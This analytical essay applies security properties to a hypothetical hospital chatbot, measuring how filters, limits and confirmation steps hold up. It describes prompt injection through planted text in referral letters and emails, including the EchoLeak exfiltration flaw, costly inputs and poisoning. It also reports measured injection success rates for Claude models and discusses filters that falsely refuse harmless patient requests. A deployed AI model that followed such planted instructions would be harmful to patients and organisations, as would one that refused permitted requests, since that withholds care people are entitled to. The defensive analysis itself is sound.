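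One of their tests is to change a personal detail, such as the patient's age, and see whether the prediction disappears. If it does, the model may have memorised that patient. But some illnesses depend on age, so a changed prediction is only a reason to investigate. Ronaghi and colleagues' comparison is more reliable, although it shows whether a model leaks across a group of patients and can't show where any one answer came from.

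An assistant's guess can harm a patient even if it isn't based on the patient's record. Kato and colleagues treat confidentiality as a property of the information system and privacy as an effect on people. If the assistant infers from what a relative typed that a patient probably has HIV, and tells the relative, it harms the patient's privacy even though the hospital's records stayed confidential.

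An invented record is mainly a problem of accuracy, because no medical fact has left the hospital. But a reader can't tell that the record is invented, and the patient may suffer just as much as from a true disclosure. If the assistant attaches an invented diagnosis to a real patient's name, it may also have revealed that this person is a patient.

In the third case, NIST's and ISO's definitions set no minimum rate, so a single answer that reveals the secret is enough. Cooper and colleagues call text extractable only if the model produces it more readily than comparable text that wasn't in its training data, and an attacker can get it within a realistic number of attempts. If one answer in a thousand reveals the secret, an attacker needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, so the secret meets the second condition if the attacker can ask 10,000 questions but not if the limit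 is 100. By their measure, Llama 3.1 70B has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could extract only 12.3% of the book word for word.

How well differential privacy protects a secret depends on how easy the secret is to guess. Suppose a ten-digit phone number appears in one training record, and a model trained without that record would produce it by luck in one answer in 10 billion. Pure differential privacy guarantees that training on the record multiplies that probability by at most e^ε, averaged over the randomness in training. The number could then appear in up to about three answers in 10 million at ε = 8, and in nearly one in a thousand at ε = 16. So ε = 8 can protect a phone number well, but it guarantees very little to a patient who wants to hide that the hospital used her messages at all. It also gives little protection to a diagnosis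 such as HIV, because a model can easily guess the right one of two possible answers.

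## Integrity when there is no single correct output

Private training can leave the hospital with an assistant that leaks less and states more falsehoods. Whether a falsehood is also a security failure depends on what integrity means for text that a model has only just written. A short argument suggests that it means nothing there:

1. To check the integrity of information, an auditor compares it with a reference state, such as an approved copy.
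2. A generative model's output has no reference state, because many different replies can be acceptable.
3. So nobody can check the integrity of the output.

The conclusion follows, but both premises are only partly true.

### Checking against a copy or against a rule

Comparing with an approved copy works well for weights, which the hospital already checks against the supplier's signature. But the signature covers only the weights file, and the assistant's behaviour also depends on everything the model reads. With the same validly signed weights, the assistant can answer one patient correctly and cancel another patient's scan because of a sentence in a referral letter. NIST's outline for predictive AI notes that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour, and changing the configuration doesn't require changing the weights.

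Training data has the same problem. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) explains that cryptography can protect a data set on its way from a trusted source, but can't establish that the data was correct when it left. The paper, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, adds that up to 30% of a data set may be mislabelled even without an attack.

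Older systems have another way to check integrity. A booking database can use rules, called integrity constraints, to reject a second patient in the same slot or a date of birth in the future. Thousands of schedules would satisfy these rules, so the database has no single correct schedule to compare against, but it can still reject any that break them.

Some outputs do have a reference state. The question "What time is my scan?" has one correct answer, which the hospital can look up. A reminder to fast before the scan has no single correct wording, but once the model finishes it, that text becomes the reference copy, and the software can sign it to detect any later change. If the hospital also switches off sampling and fixes the order of the arithmetic, it can rerun a logged request to confirm that the reply came from the approved model, though neither check shows that the model should have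 written that reply.

The hospital needs a rule for that. Villa and colleagues represent the rule as a predicate φ, a test that takes the prompt, the context and the result and returns 1 if the result is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. Any number of different results can pass. They want φ to cover correctness, usefulness and harmlessness, but they accept that nobody can implement a test that broad. In one of their examples, a user asks for the next meeting and the assistant gives the correct but useless reply that it is the one after the current meeting.

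Narrower rules are easier to apply. The rule "Never cancel an appointment unless its patient asked for that" doesn't cover most of what the assistant does, but a clerk with the log can usually tell whether the assistant broke it. The argument against output integrity therefore fails for rules like this one, though it is still a good argument against any supplier's claim to verify that every reply is right.

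### Six cases under two definitions

The American definition of integrity is about protecting information from improper change or destruction, while the ISO definition is about whether the information is accurate and complete. The table applies both definitions to the hospital's assistant.

| Case | American definition | ISO definition |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder alters the weights | Loss | Loss, if "accurate" means matching the approved file |
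| Someone poisons the training data | Loss if they changed stored data without permission; unclear if they sent false messages through the ordinary chat | Loss if the data are now false or incomplete |
| A patient words a message so that the assistant wrongly treats it as urgent | No clear loss, since nobody altered any stored information | Loss, because the urgency rating is wrong |
| A referral letter contains a hidden instruction to cancel a scan | No loss when the letter arrives; loss when the assistant changes the schedule | Loss once the schedule is wrong |
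| The assistant gives a false answer that nobody provoked | No loss | Loss |
| The assistant gives two different answers to one question | No loss | Loss only if at least one answer is inaccurate or incomplete |

Altered weights are the easiest case because they can be compared with an approved file. Poisoned data are harder, because a hospital that fine-tunes on patients' messages lets patients write part of its training data. Someone who sends a hundred false messages may have permission to send every one. On a strict reading, nobody has made an unauthorized change, though the word "improper" in the statute may be broad enough to cover this.

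ISO's definition can miss poisoning for a different reason, since a poisoned message can be true word for word and still teach the model a harmful association. The poisoned model may also pass ordinary accuracy tests. Berghoff and colleagues describe one that still reads normal traffic signs correctly but mistakes a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it for a 100 speed limit sign.

The two definitions differ most clearly on the unprovoked false answer. The answer is inaccurate, but nobody has changed any information, so there is no loss of integrity under the American definition. If a clerk then copies the answer into a patient's record, that change is arguably improper but still not unauthorized, like the nurse's wrong dose.

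Under either definition, two answers can differ without there being a fault. For example, "Your scan is at 9" and "Please come at nine o'clock" can both be right. If one reply gives 9 and the other gives 10, at least one of them is wrong, so inconsistency is good evidence of inaccuracy when a question has a single answer. A model can also repeat the same mistake every time, so consistent replies are weaker evidence that it is accurate.

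### Whether integrity needs an attacker

Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, an essay on the website of the security writer Bruce Schneier, defends a broader view than either official definition. It divides integrity into four areas:

- Input integrity is the quality and authenticity of what enters a system. In 2021, one mistaken command set off a global outage at Facebook.
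- Processing integrity means turning inputs into outputs correctly. The essay's example is the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, which affected 55 million people after a control-room process failed to refresh.
- Storage integrity is the correctness of information while a system stores or transmits it. In 2023, a corrupted database file led the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration to halt all departing flights.
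- Contextual integrity means that information flows in line with people's expectations. A smart speaker that uses family conversations to build advertising profiles violates it, even if the profiles are accurate.

None of these examples involves an attacker. On this view, the assistant's unprovoked false answer would be a failure of processing integrity. The essay lists prompt injection as a failure of input integrity.

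The broad view has practical advantages. A patient who misses a scan suffers equally whether a planted sentence or the model's own mistake caused the cancellation, and the clerk who discovers it may not know which it was. Some safeguards also work regardless of the cause. For example, the hospital could restore the appointment with an undo button, which the essay counts as an integrity feature.

But a definition this broad covers much of the other two properties. The essay classifies a 2023 bug that showed ChatGPT users other people's chats as a failure of storage integrity, although the obvious harm was to confidentiality. The 2024 CrowdStrike update obviously harmed availability by crashing 8.5 million Windows computers, but the essay classifies it as a failure of processing integrity. An auditor who saw only the word "integrity" would learn little about what had gone wrong. These examples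 help explain why the abstract of *Integrity in a World of AI*, a talk also posted on Schneier on Security, calls integrity the most elusive of the three properties.

Bieringer and colleagues take the opposite position for their reporting scheme. They regard unethical uses of AI as fundamentally different from AI security incidents because unethical uses involve no attacker. But their initial definition of a security incident doesn't mention an attacker. It requires an effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability that leads to harm. Since they use ISO's definition of integrity, a false answer that injured a patient would qualify. They exclude such mistakes by also requiring that a report record the attacker's malicious intent.

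Attacks and accidents are worth treating separately because attackers search for the inputs that make a system fail. A mistake that one patient in a million would trigger by chance can become routine once somebody finds the right wording and reuses it, so a low average error rate is weak evidence of safety from attack. Attacks and accidents also need different remedies, since a filter for planted instructions doesn't prevent the model's own mistakes, and a model that makes fewer mistakes may still follow planted instructions.

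Villa and colleagues count incorrect responses as integrity failures, but call them security problems if an attacker caused them and safety problems otherwise. They apply the same φ to both. For the hospital, this seems better than arguing over what "integrity" means, because it can count every wrong cancellation and still keep separate figures for accidents and attacks.

### A probabilistic definition

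Output integrity can then be a claim about how often a system breaks a written rule. Let x be everything the assistant receives, including retrieved documents, and let y be what it does in response. Let R(x, y) be 1 if y keeps the rule and 0 if y breaks it. The system meets the thresholds α and β if

Pr[R(x, y) = 0] ≤ α for a stated range of ordinary inputs, and

Pr[R(x, y) = 0] ≤ β for every attacker of a stated kind.

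The probabilities cover sampling randomness, numerical variation and the variety of inputs. The definition does not require two runs to produce the same text.

Villa and colleagues express the same idea with two other numbers. A system is p-complete if its results satisfy φ with probability at least p when there is no attacker. It is ε-secure if no attacker of the stated kind can raise the probability of failure above 1 − p + ε. In the notation above, α = 1 − p and β = 1 − p + ε.

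A buyer needs to know both how often an assistant breaks the rule in ordinary use and how much attacks increase that rate (ε). If an assistant breaks the rule 30% of the time in ordinary use and 31% under attack, ε is only 0.01. A supplier could then truthfully say that attackers make almost no difference, although the assistant is unusable.

The range of inputs matters just as much. In the formal definition, p has to hold for prompts chosen by any efficient procedure that can't see the model. One such procedure asks only extremely hard questions, so few real models could achieve a high p. A hospital has to be more specific about its inputs. Berghoff and colleagues recommend that developers first specify the expected inputs, how common each kind is, which unusual cases matter, and the required accuracy and robustness.

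The attacker's powers must also be limited, because an attacker who controls all the training data can win trivially by teaching a model that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can. Villa and colleagues exclude such wins from their definition. They also acknowledge that φ reflects the goals of whoever writes it. If a developer wants the model to say that elephants can fly, that answer satisfies the developer's φ. The hospital therefore learns little from a supplier's claim that its model follows the rules until it has read those rules.

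### Wrong cancellations

The hospital could apply the definition to cancellations as follows. The numbers are assumptions for the sake of the example.

1. Rule: the appointment system cancels an appointment only if its patient asked for that in the current session.
2. Ordinary inputs: sessions in English with logged-in patients, and letters from clinics that the hospital works with. The claim covers one version of the model and one system prompt.
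3. Attacker: someone who can get text into a referral letter but has no staff account and can't alter the weights.
4. Thresholds: at most one wrong cancellation in 10,000 ordinary sessions, and at most one for every 100 malicious letters.

With 50,000 ordinary sessions a year, the hospital would average no more than five wrong cancellations. If an attacker sends 20 letters, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Whether those thresholds are acceptable depends on which appointments the assistant can cancel. The hospital would need to run tests to estimate whether the assistant meets them.

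The rule concerns completed cancellations, so the clerk's check counts towards meeting it. If the clerk catches 90% of wrong requests, the expected number of accidental cancellations falls from five a year to one every two years. The chance that one of the 20 letters succeeds falls to about 2%, provided the clerk catches attacks equally often. The clerk may catch fewer of them, because an attacker can make the assistant add a plausible reason, such as that the patient has moved away, while an accidental mistake is less likely to come with one. The hospital would have to measure the two catch rates separately.

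A confirmation box would make the rule easier to enforce. The software could show the patient the appointment's date and purpose, and cancel the appointment only after the patient presses a button. A letter could still cause the box to appear, and some patients would press the button without reading the details, but the letter alone could no longer cancel an appointment.

This design resembles one that Villa and colleagues analyse, in which a "creative" component proposes a result and a "boring" one accepts or rejects it. They prove that if each component is complete and secure for its own part of φ, the combination is complete and secure for the whole. They warn that the boring component may have to be about as complex as the creative one. That is likely if it has to judge whether medical advice is harmless. For a cancellation, a few lines of ordinary code can check whether the patient pressed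 the button.

An assistant that refused every cancellation would also never break the rule. The hospital therefore needs a second rule, for example that at least 99% of genuine requests go through. Without it, a supplier could improve the integrity figure by making the assistant less useful.

The rule handles most of the six cases consistently. A misleading message, a hidden instruction and an unprovoked mistake all count as integrity failures if they lead to a wrong cancellation, and two different wordings of a correct reply don't. But altered weights would not count until they caused a wrong cancellation, and the hospital wants to know about an intruder before then, so it should keep the signature check alongside the rule.

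### SI-10(3), "Predictable Behavior"

SI-10(3) in NIST's catalogue, an enhancement of input validation, is called "Predictable Behavior", a name that seems to rule out language models altogether. NIST lists it among the further controls it proposes for the predictive-AI overlay, but the January 2026 outline has no advice on how to apply it.

Despite its broad name, *SI-10(3) Predictable Behavior* covers only invalid inputs. The catalogue entry, as copied on myctrl.tools, requires an organisation to verify that its system responds to them "in a predictable and documented manner". The accompanying guidance is about returning to a known state without harmful side effects. The control doesn't require a system to give the same output every time.

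Many predictive systems can reject invalid inputs. If a program that forecasts equipment failures receives a temperature of −400 °C, which is physically impossible, it can discard the reading and alert an engineer. For some ordinary software, assessors assume compliance. *Big Sur*, a check for Apple's macOS from the security company Tenable, states that "the technology inherently meets this requirement" and that no fix is needed.

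A language model has no comparable boundary between valid and invalid text, since it will continue almost any string. A referral letter with a hidden instruction may come from the right clinic, in the right format, with accurate medical details. If the hospital defines such letters as invalid, it has to detect them, and a learned filter will miss some. OWASP's control for anomalous input may not help, since a polite request for a cancellation isn't necessarily unusual.

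Elsewhere in the outline, NIST suggests parsing input for system-level commands, much as software identifies SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a form. The comparison is only partly helpful because SQL has a formal grammar that lets programmers keep commands separate from data. In a letter, "please cancel Tuesday's scan" may be an instruction to the assistant, a note to the receptionist or a quotation from the patient, and its grammar doesn't show which.

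SI-10(3) is more useful where the model's output becomes another program's input. The appointment system can treat each request from the assistant as untrusted. If a request lacks an appointment number or names somebody else's appointment, the system can reject it, leave the schedule unchanged and notify a clerk. The hospital can document and test that response, however much the model's wording varies. A well-formed request to cancel the right patient's scan for the wrong reason would still pass, so the control supports the hospital's rule but doesn't replace it.

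### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft and NVD rated differently. An attacker could use it to obtain confidential data by manipulating the assistant's behaviour. An email from an outsider could lead Copilot to retrieve other data from the recipient's organisation and send it where the outsider could see it. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes this as a zero-click attack, meaning that the victim didn't have to do anything. The security company Aim Security discovered the flaw, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the service and reported no known exploitation against customers.

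In GCVE's record, Microsoft and NVD differ only on integrity (low against none) and on scope, which is whether the damage reached beyond the vulnerable component. The CVSS 3.1 formula gives these scores for the four possible combinations:

| Integrity rating | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 (NVD) | 8.6 |
| Low | 8.2 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

The disagreement about integrity accounts for only 0.7 of the 1.8 points between the two scores. The other 1.1 points come from the scope.

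GCVE's record gives no reasons for either integrity rating. NVD's rating fits the American definition, since the attacker obtained information without changing any. Microsoft's rating of "low" makes sense if an outsider's influence over Copilot's behaviour counts as a limited loss of integrity. OWASP would classify the manipulation itself under integrity, as it does prompt injection in general. Villa and colleagues list prompt injection under confidentiality in their table of attacks, but describe it in their text as violating the system's integrity.

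These labels conflict less than they seem to, because some describe the cause and others the consequence. Intruder, a security company, lists another command injection flaw in Copilot. This flaw lets an attacker tamper with information, and is rated none for confidentiality, high for integrity and none for availability. Its score is 7.5, the same as NVD's score for EchoLeak, which has a similar cause but opposite property ratings.

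The cause is also hard to classify. An August 2025 copy of the EchoLeak record lists the weakness as CWE-77, command injection, but GCVE's current copy lists it as CWE-74, a broader category for injection. Both categories concern a failure to neutralise "special elements", such as the punctuation that marks a command in code, whereas an instruction to an assistant can consist entirely of ordinary words.

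Bieringer and colleagues' reporting scheme records cause and consequence separately. It lists the type of attack and its target under the vulnerability, and the effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability under the incident. One vulnerability can have several incidents. If the same weakness in the hospital's assistant led to a leaked record on Monday and a cancelled scan on Tuesday, the hospital would report one vulnerability and two incidents, marking confidentiality for Monday and integrity for Tuesday.

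Rating integrity separately from confidentiality also helps teams choose controls. A team that saw only the confidentiality rating for EchoLeak might have started by encrypting stored data, which would not have helped because Copilot had permission to read it. A filter that caught the instruction in the email would have addressed the cause. Restricting where Copilot could send data would have prevented the leak even if Copilot had still followed the instruction.

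## Availability when the service runs but its answers get worse

When a booking system goes down, staff see an error message and pick up the phone. Failures of the hospital's assistant can be harder to notice, because it can keep replying while its replies become slower, more expensive or less accurate. The usual availability measures detect only some of these failures.

### Uptime and response time

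NIST uses the American definition of availability, which is timely and reliable access to and use of information. This definition doesn't require an attacker, so an overloaded server counts as a loss of availability just as a sabotaged one does. The definition in synac, an online glossary, is more useful to a buyer because it depends on whether users who want a service get the one that the system's design specifies. The glossary also includes the objection that "timely, reliable access" mixes availability with reliability, which is a different property.

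Engineers usually measure availability with two numbers. The first is uptime, the share of time or requests for which the service works. According to Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter on setting targets for services, companies describe high uptime by its number of nines, so 99% is "2 nines" and 99.999% is "5 nines". The chapter gives 99.95% as the target for Compute Engine, Google's service for renting computers. Over a year, 99% uptime allows more than three and a half days of downtime, 99.95% about four hours, and 99.999% about five minutes.

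The second number is latency, or how long a user waits. Google's example is a search service with an average latency below 100 milliseconds. A low average can include some long waits. If 95 patients wait one second and five wait a minute, the average is about four seconds, although no patient waited that long or close to it. handbook-hld's *SLI, SLO, SLA, and Error Budgets*, a teaching page, recommends a target for the share of requests that finish within a set time, such as 99% within 300 milliseconds.

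Neither number measures the quality of the replies. KubeDojo's *SLIs, SLOs, and Error Budgets*, another teaching page, counts a request as successful for uptime unless the server returns an error code in the 500s, and measures correctness separately. If the assistant gives a patient the wrong time for a scan, that reply still counts towards uptime.

### Inputs that use up capacity or money

A language model computes its reply one token at a time, so some messages take more computation to answer than others. In a resource exhaustion attack, someone exploits this by sending inputs that take an unusually large amount of computation. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls these energy-latency attacks and notes that the attacker only needs to be able to send queries.

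Suppose the hospital's server can write 2,000 tokens a second across all users, and a normal reply takes 200 tokens. Someone finds a message that makes the model write 20,000 tokens, as much as 100 normal replies. Even with the hospital's limit of ten messages a minute, one account can request 200,000 tokens a minute from a server that can write only 120,000. A cap of 1,000 tokens per reply would limit that account to 10,000 tokens a minute, or about 8% of capacity.

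If the hospital rents the model instead, the supplier may have enough capacity to answer every request, and the hospital pays for every answer. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the uncapped account would cost $2 a minute, or $2,880 a day. OWASP calls this a "denial of wallet". Uptime and latency can look normal. A monthly spending limit of $5,000 would stop the loss within two days but also shut down the assistant for the rest of the month. A separate limit for each account avoids the shutdown, unless the attacker has many accounts.

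The attacker doesn't need an account if the assistant reads outside documents. Vassilev and colleagues describe planted text that tells a model to perform a time-consuming task before it answers. The text can be short, such as an instruction to perform a step repeatedly. If a referral letter contained it, the hospital's rate limit would count the request as one ordinary message from a patient.

OWASP recommends limits on the resources each agent or session can use, including computing time, memory, tool calls and total running time. It says the surrounding infrastructure should enforce them, because an agent following an attacker's instructions can't be trusted to limit itself. These limits cap the damage, but an attacker can still do harm within them.

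### A weaker assistant under load

Overload can also make the assistant's answers worse without making it slower. Suppose the supplier sends some requests to a smaller model when its servers are busy. In one busy hour, 300 of the hospital's 1,000 requests go to the smaller model. If the usual model gets 5% of its replies wrong and the smaller one 15%, the hospital should expect 80 wrong replies in that hour instead of 50. Uptime is still 100%, and latency may improve because smaller models are usually faster.

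Losing retrieval can do more harm. If the search for a patient's record times out, badly designed software might pass the model an empty result and let it answer anyway. The model could then give general advice about fasting before a scan and miss a specific instruction in the patient's record. The patient couldn't tell from the reply that the search had failed.

Whether a switch of models counts as a loss of availability depends on what the hospital bought. Under synac's definition, a weaker model is a failure if the system's design specifies a stronger one. If the contract specifies only "an AI assistant", the supplier can argue that the service remained available. Losing retrieval is more clearly a loss of availability, because the assistant can no longer use the information in the record.

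Vassilev and colleagues treat a similar failure as an attack on availability. Their definition for generative AI includes access to a model's "outputs or functionality", and one of their examples is planted text instructing a chatbot not to use its search tool. An overloaded search service could affect the patient in the same way, but their taxonomy covers only attacks. Security and safety teams may each leave this kind of failure to the other. According to Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, security work has mostly assumed an adversary, while safety work has concentrated on accidents. The hospital should decide in advance who investigates when the assistant's answers get worse without an attack.

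Silent degradation also undermines the hospital's reason for rating availability as low. The hospital assumed that staff would open the records directly and patients would phone, but people do that only if they know something is wrong. If nobody notices, they keep relying on the assistant, and the harm is closer to the kind that led the hospital to rate integrity as high.

A fallback can still be sensible, since a weaker model is better than none for questions about parking. OWASP's possible responses to a suspected attack include reducing functionality and telling users when the system may be unreliable. The hospital could do both by turning off cancellations and showing a notice whenever the weaker model is running.

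### The dispute over poisoning

Poisoning can lower a model's accuracy for everyone. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters that learn from examples. The attackers sent spam containing long runs of words common in legitimate email. The filters learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages. Another method is label flipping, in which the attacker adds training examples with wrong labels. Damaging the whole model this way may take a large share of bad examples.

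In its attack codes, NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks that make a model's answers worse overall as attacks on availability, because a model that is bad enough at its job is effectively unusable. It classifies poisoning aimed at particular results as an attack on integrity. Berghoff and colleagues question this usage in a footnote to their 2020 paper on the security of neural networks, because the common attacks on "availability" work by violating the integrity of a system's output on a large scale. However, they accept that researchers have widely adopted the usage.

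The disagreement is partly about what has to be available. A poisoned model still runs and answers, so the attack violates availability only if what must be available is a useful service rather than the model itself. NIST's wording can support either view. Vassilev's slides on the taxonomy define integrity violations as those that "cause incorrect model output", which would cover poisoning that makes a model wrong about everything. The full taxonomy adds that the output must align with the attacker's objective, but this poisoning could still meet that condition if the attacker's objective is for the model to fail.

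It may help to ask how the errors affect the people who depend on the system. The poisoned spam filter keeps legitimate mail from its recipients, so availability is a natural label. The label fits less well in another case that Vassilev and colleagues list. Some systems that detect attacks on industrial plants retrain on data from the plant's own sensors, and an attacker can feed them false signals until they no longer recognise a real attack. Operators can still use such a detector, but it wrongly indicates that all is well, which looks more like a loss of integrity. A hospital assistant that gave every patient slightly worse answers would also look more like a loss of integrity, at least until patients stopped using it.

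The choice changes the labels that controls receive. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method called Region of Non-Interest, which drops a training example if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. The method suits general degradation but could easily miss a poisoned message aimed at one patient, because one extra mistake barely changes overall accuracy. The table compares it with two other checks on training data.

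| Check on training data | What it can catch | Label if general degradation is an availability loss | Label if it is an integrity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop examples that lower accuracy | Mainly general degradation | Availability | Integrity |
| Look for examples that differ from the rest | Some general and some targeted poisoning | Availability and integrity | Integrity |
| Verify that nobody has changed an approved data set | Either kind, if it happened after approval | Availability and integrity | Integrity |

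The first check's label changes completely. Suppose a catalogue required this check only on systems rated moderate or high for the property it protects. The assistant is rated high for integrity and low for availability, so the military hospital would have to use the check if it were labelled as protecting integrity but could skip it if it were labelled as protecting availability, even though the check and the attack would be the same.

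A hospital that takes its labels from NIST's attack codes should check them against the taxonomy's main text, because in June 2025 NIST posted a notice of an error on the page where Vassilev and colleagues' index of codes begins.

Poisoning that makes a model worse overall is easier to detect than targeted poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues say that ordinary performance measures usually reveal it, because the drop is large. The hospital can run the same test questions on each new version of the model before patients use it, though a small drop could still be hard to tell apart from chance.

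### Harmless requests that the assistant refuses

Filters can also cause false refusals, which uptime doesn't measure. In a false refusal, the assistant declines a harmless request, either because a filter blocked it or because the model itself refused. For example, a patient might write, "Ignore my last message and cancel Tuesday's appointment instead." The input filter may block this reasonable correction because it closely resembles a prompt injection. The output filter may block a reply to a mother about her son's appointment because it contains another patient's name. In both cases, the server returns a polite message within a second and records the request as successful.

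For the patient, this is a loss of availability, because she asked for information she was entitled to and didn't get it. OWASP warns that false positives can hinder users and that overly aggressive responses to suspected attacks can disrupt legitimate use.

A low average rate of false refusals can hide a much higher rate for users who ask about certain topics. Suppose patients send 1,000 harmless messages, of which 20 ask about the maximum dose of a medicine. The filters block eight of those 20 and two of the other 980. The false refusal rate is 1% overall but 40% for the questions about doses. Resending a blocked message won't help if the filter always gives the same message the same score.

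An attacker can also use the filters against patients. If the input filter checks retrieved documents, a sentence that looks like an attack could make it block an entire referral letter. The filter would stop the instruction, but the assistant couldn't use the rest of the letter. Removing only the suspicious sentence would keep more of the letter available but could leave part of an attack in place.

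The hospital can't count false refusals automatically, because software that could always recognise a harmless request would not have refused it. A clerk has to review a sample of refusals to estimate the number. The hospital should then divide that estimate by the number of harmless requests. Dividing by all requests would make the rate look better whenever an attacker sent many malicious ones.

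### A four-part service target

The hospital could put the following target in its contract with the supplier. The numbers are assumptions for the sake of the example.

1. Response time: at least 95% of requests get a complete reply within five seconds. Errors and timeouts count as misses, so this part also covers uptime.
2. Minimum model version: at least 99.9% of replies come from a version that the hospital has approved. The software logs the version with each reply, as OWASP recommends.
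3. Working retrieval: when a request needs a record or the schedule, the software fetches the current one at least 99.5% of the time. If a search fails, the assistant tells the patient so.
4. Ceiling on false refusals: the assistant refuses at most 1% of harmless requests overall, and at most 3% in any group that the hospital names, such as questions about medicines.

The target for model versions should apply to each busy hour as well as each month. The 300 requests that went to the smaller model made up 30% of requests during the hour they were sent. If the hospital gets 400,000 requests a month, those 300 are only 0.075% of the total, so the supplier would still meet the monthly target.

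The next table shows which failures each part would detect.

| Failure | Response time | Model version | Retrieval | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server goes down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Costly inputs overload the server | Yes | If the supplier switches models | If searches time out | No |
| Costly inputs run up the bill | Only once a spending limit stops the service | No | No | No |
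| The supplier switches to a weaker model | No | Yes | No | If the weaker model refuses more |
| The search for records fails | Only if patients wait longer | No | Yes | No |
| A new filter is too strict | No | No | If it blocks retrieved documents | Yes |
| Poisoning lowers accuracy for everyone | No | Only if testing kept the version off the approved list | No | If the model refuses more |

The second part depends on how well the hospital approves versions. Requiring a minimum version number would not be enough, because a newer version can be worse than an older one, and a poisoned model can have the right number. The hospital should approve a version only after it passes a fixed set of test questions. If the hospital rents the model, it also relies on the supplier to report the version honestly, so it should repeat the test from time to time, including at busy hours.

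Retrieval needs its own test, since a search can return an outdated document without reporting an error. The hospital could create a fictional patient, change her appointment time every day and have a program query the assistant for the time every few minutes. The assistant could rarely answer correctly without reading the current schedule.

None of the four parts would catch a growing bill in time, so the hospital also needs a spending alert.

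The four parts together are more demanding than a promise of high uptime, even though each one allows more failures than 99.95% would suggest. If every request needed a record, and the supplier only just met each part, with failures independent of each other, the share of harmless requests that passed all four would be

0.95 × 0.999 × 0.995 × 0.99 ≈ 93.5%

In practice, overload would probably cause several failures at once. More requests would then pass all four parts overall, but the failures would cluster in the busiest hours, when the most patients are using the assistant.

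A supplier could also meet one part in a way that makes another worse. Turning off the input filter would improve the hospital's service figures by reducing false refusals and speeding up replies, but it would weaken the hospital's protection against prompt injection. The hospital should therefore set a minimum share of attacks that the filters must stop, and measure that share with the same filter settings it uses to count false refusals.

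## Turning measured success rates into a rating

A supplier can truthfully claim that its filter stops 95% of attacks even if most of those attacks would have failed without it. Differentially private fine-tuning has a proven bound, but a learned filter has only its test results. Those results depend on which attacks the testers tried, how many attempts they made and what other controls were protecting the system.

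### Comparing losses with and without the control

To estimate the strength of its input filter, the hospital first chooses one property, one kind of attacker and one set of test cases. The property is integrity, and a loss is a wrong request to cancel an appointment. The attacker can get text into a referral letter but has no staff account. The test cases are malicious letters. The hospital runs every letter through the assistant once with the filter off and once with it on, changing nothing else.

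If a share p₀ of the letters succeeds without the filter and a share p₁ succeeds with it, the filter removes this share of the successful attacks:

(p₀ − p₁) / p₀

If 30% of the letters succeed without the filter and 3% with it, the filter prevents 90% of the successes. At 20 malicious letters a year, the expected number of wrong requests falls from 6 to 0.6. The success rates come from the test, but the figure of 20 letters a year is a guess about how often somebody will attack this hospital.

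Success rates measure only the probability of a loss. An undo button might make each successful attack much less harmful without changing the success rate, so testers should also record what each one did.

Anthropic has published comparisons of this kind for its Claude models. Its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes tests of "probes" that inspect the material a model fetches and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction, much as the hospital's input filter does. In coding tasks, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 9.26% of attempts without the probes and 2.05% with them, a reduction of 78%. In tasks where the model operates a computer screen, the rate was 0.07% (two successes in 2,800 attempts) with or without the probes. Because attacks rarely succeeded there even without the probes, that test can't show whether the probes work.

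A published success rate may also combine attacks that affect different properties. Anthropic reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company, that counts leaks of private data, destruction of data, system compromise and unintended payments as successes. A buyer can't get an integrity figure from the total because some of the successes are losses of confidentiality.

### Repeated attempts

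Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At a success rate of 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Gray Swan's benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which the company selected from public competitions because they worked on many models. The table compares the success rates Anthropic reports with those the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

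| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts: measured | 10 attempts: formula | 15 attempts: measured | 15 attempts: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The measured rates are all lower than the predicted ones. Rounding alone could explain this for Fable 5.1, since a true rate of 0.07% would be reported as 0.1%, and the formula would then give 0.7% for 10 attempts and 1.0% for 15. Rounding can't explain the other two models' results at 15 attempts. Even if Opus 5's true rate for one attempt were 0.35%, the lowest that rounds to 0.4%, the formula would give 5.1%, which is more than was measured.

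This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attacker always fails in 90 of 100 scenarios and succeeds half the time in the other ten. The average success rate for one attempt is 5%. After ten attempts, the attacker has succeeded in nearly all of the ten weak scenarios, so the rate is close to its 10% maximum. The formula predicts 40% because it applies the 5% average to every scenario. Fable 5.1's results are similarly uneven. At 15 attempts, the success rate was 4.1% for operating a screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for using other tools.

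The gap is wider for models that are easier to attack. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

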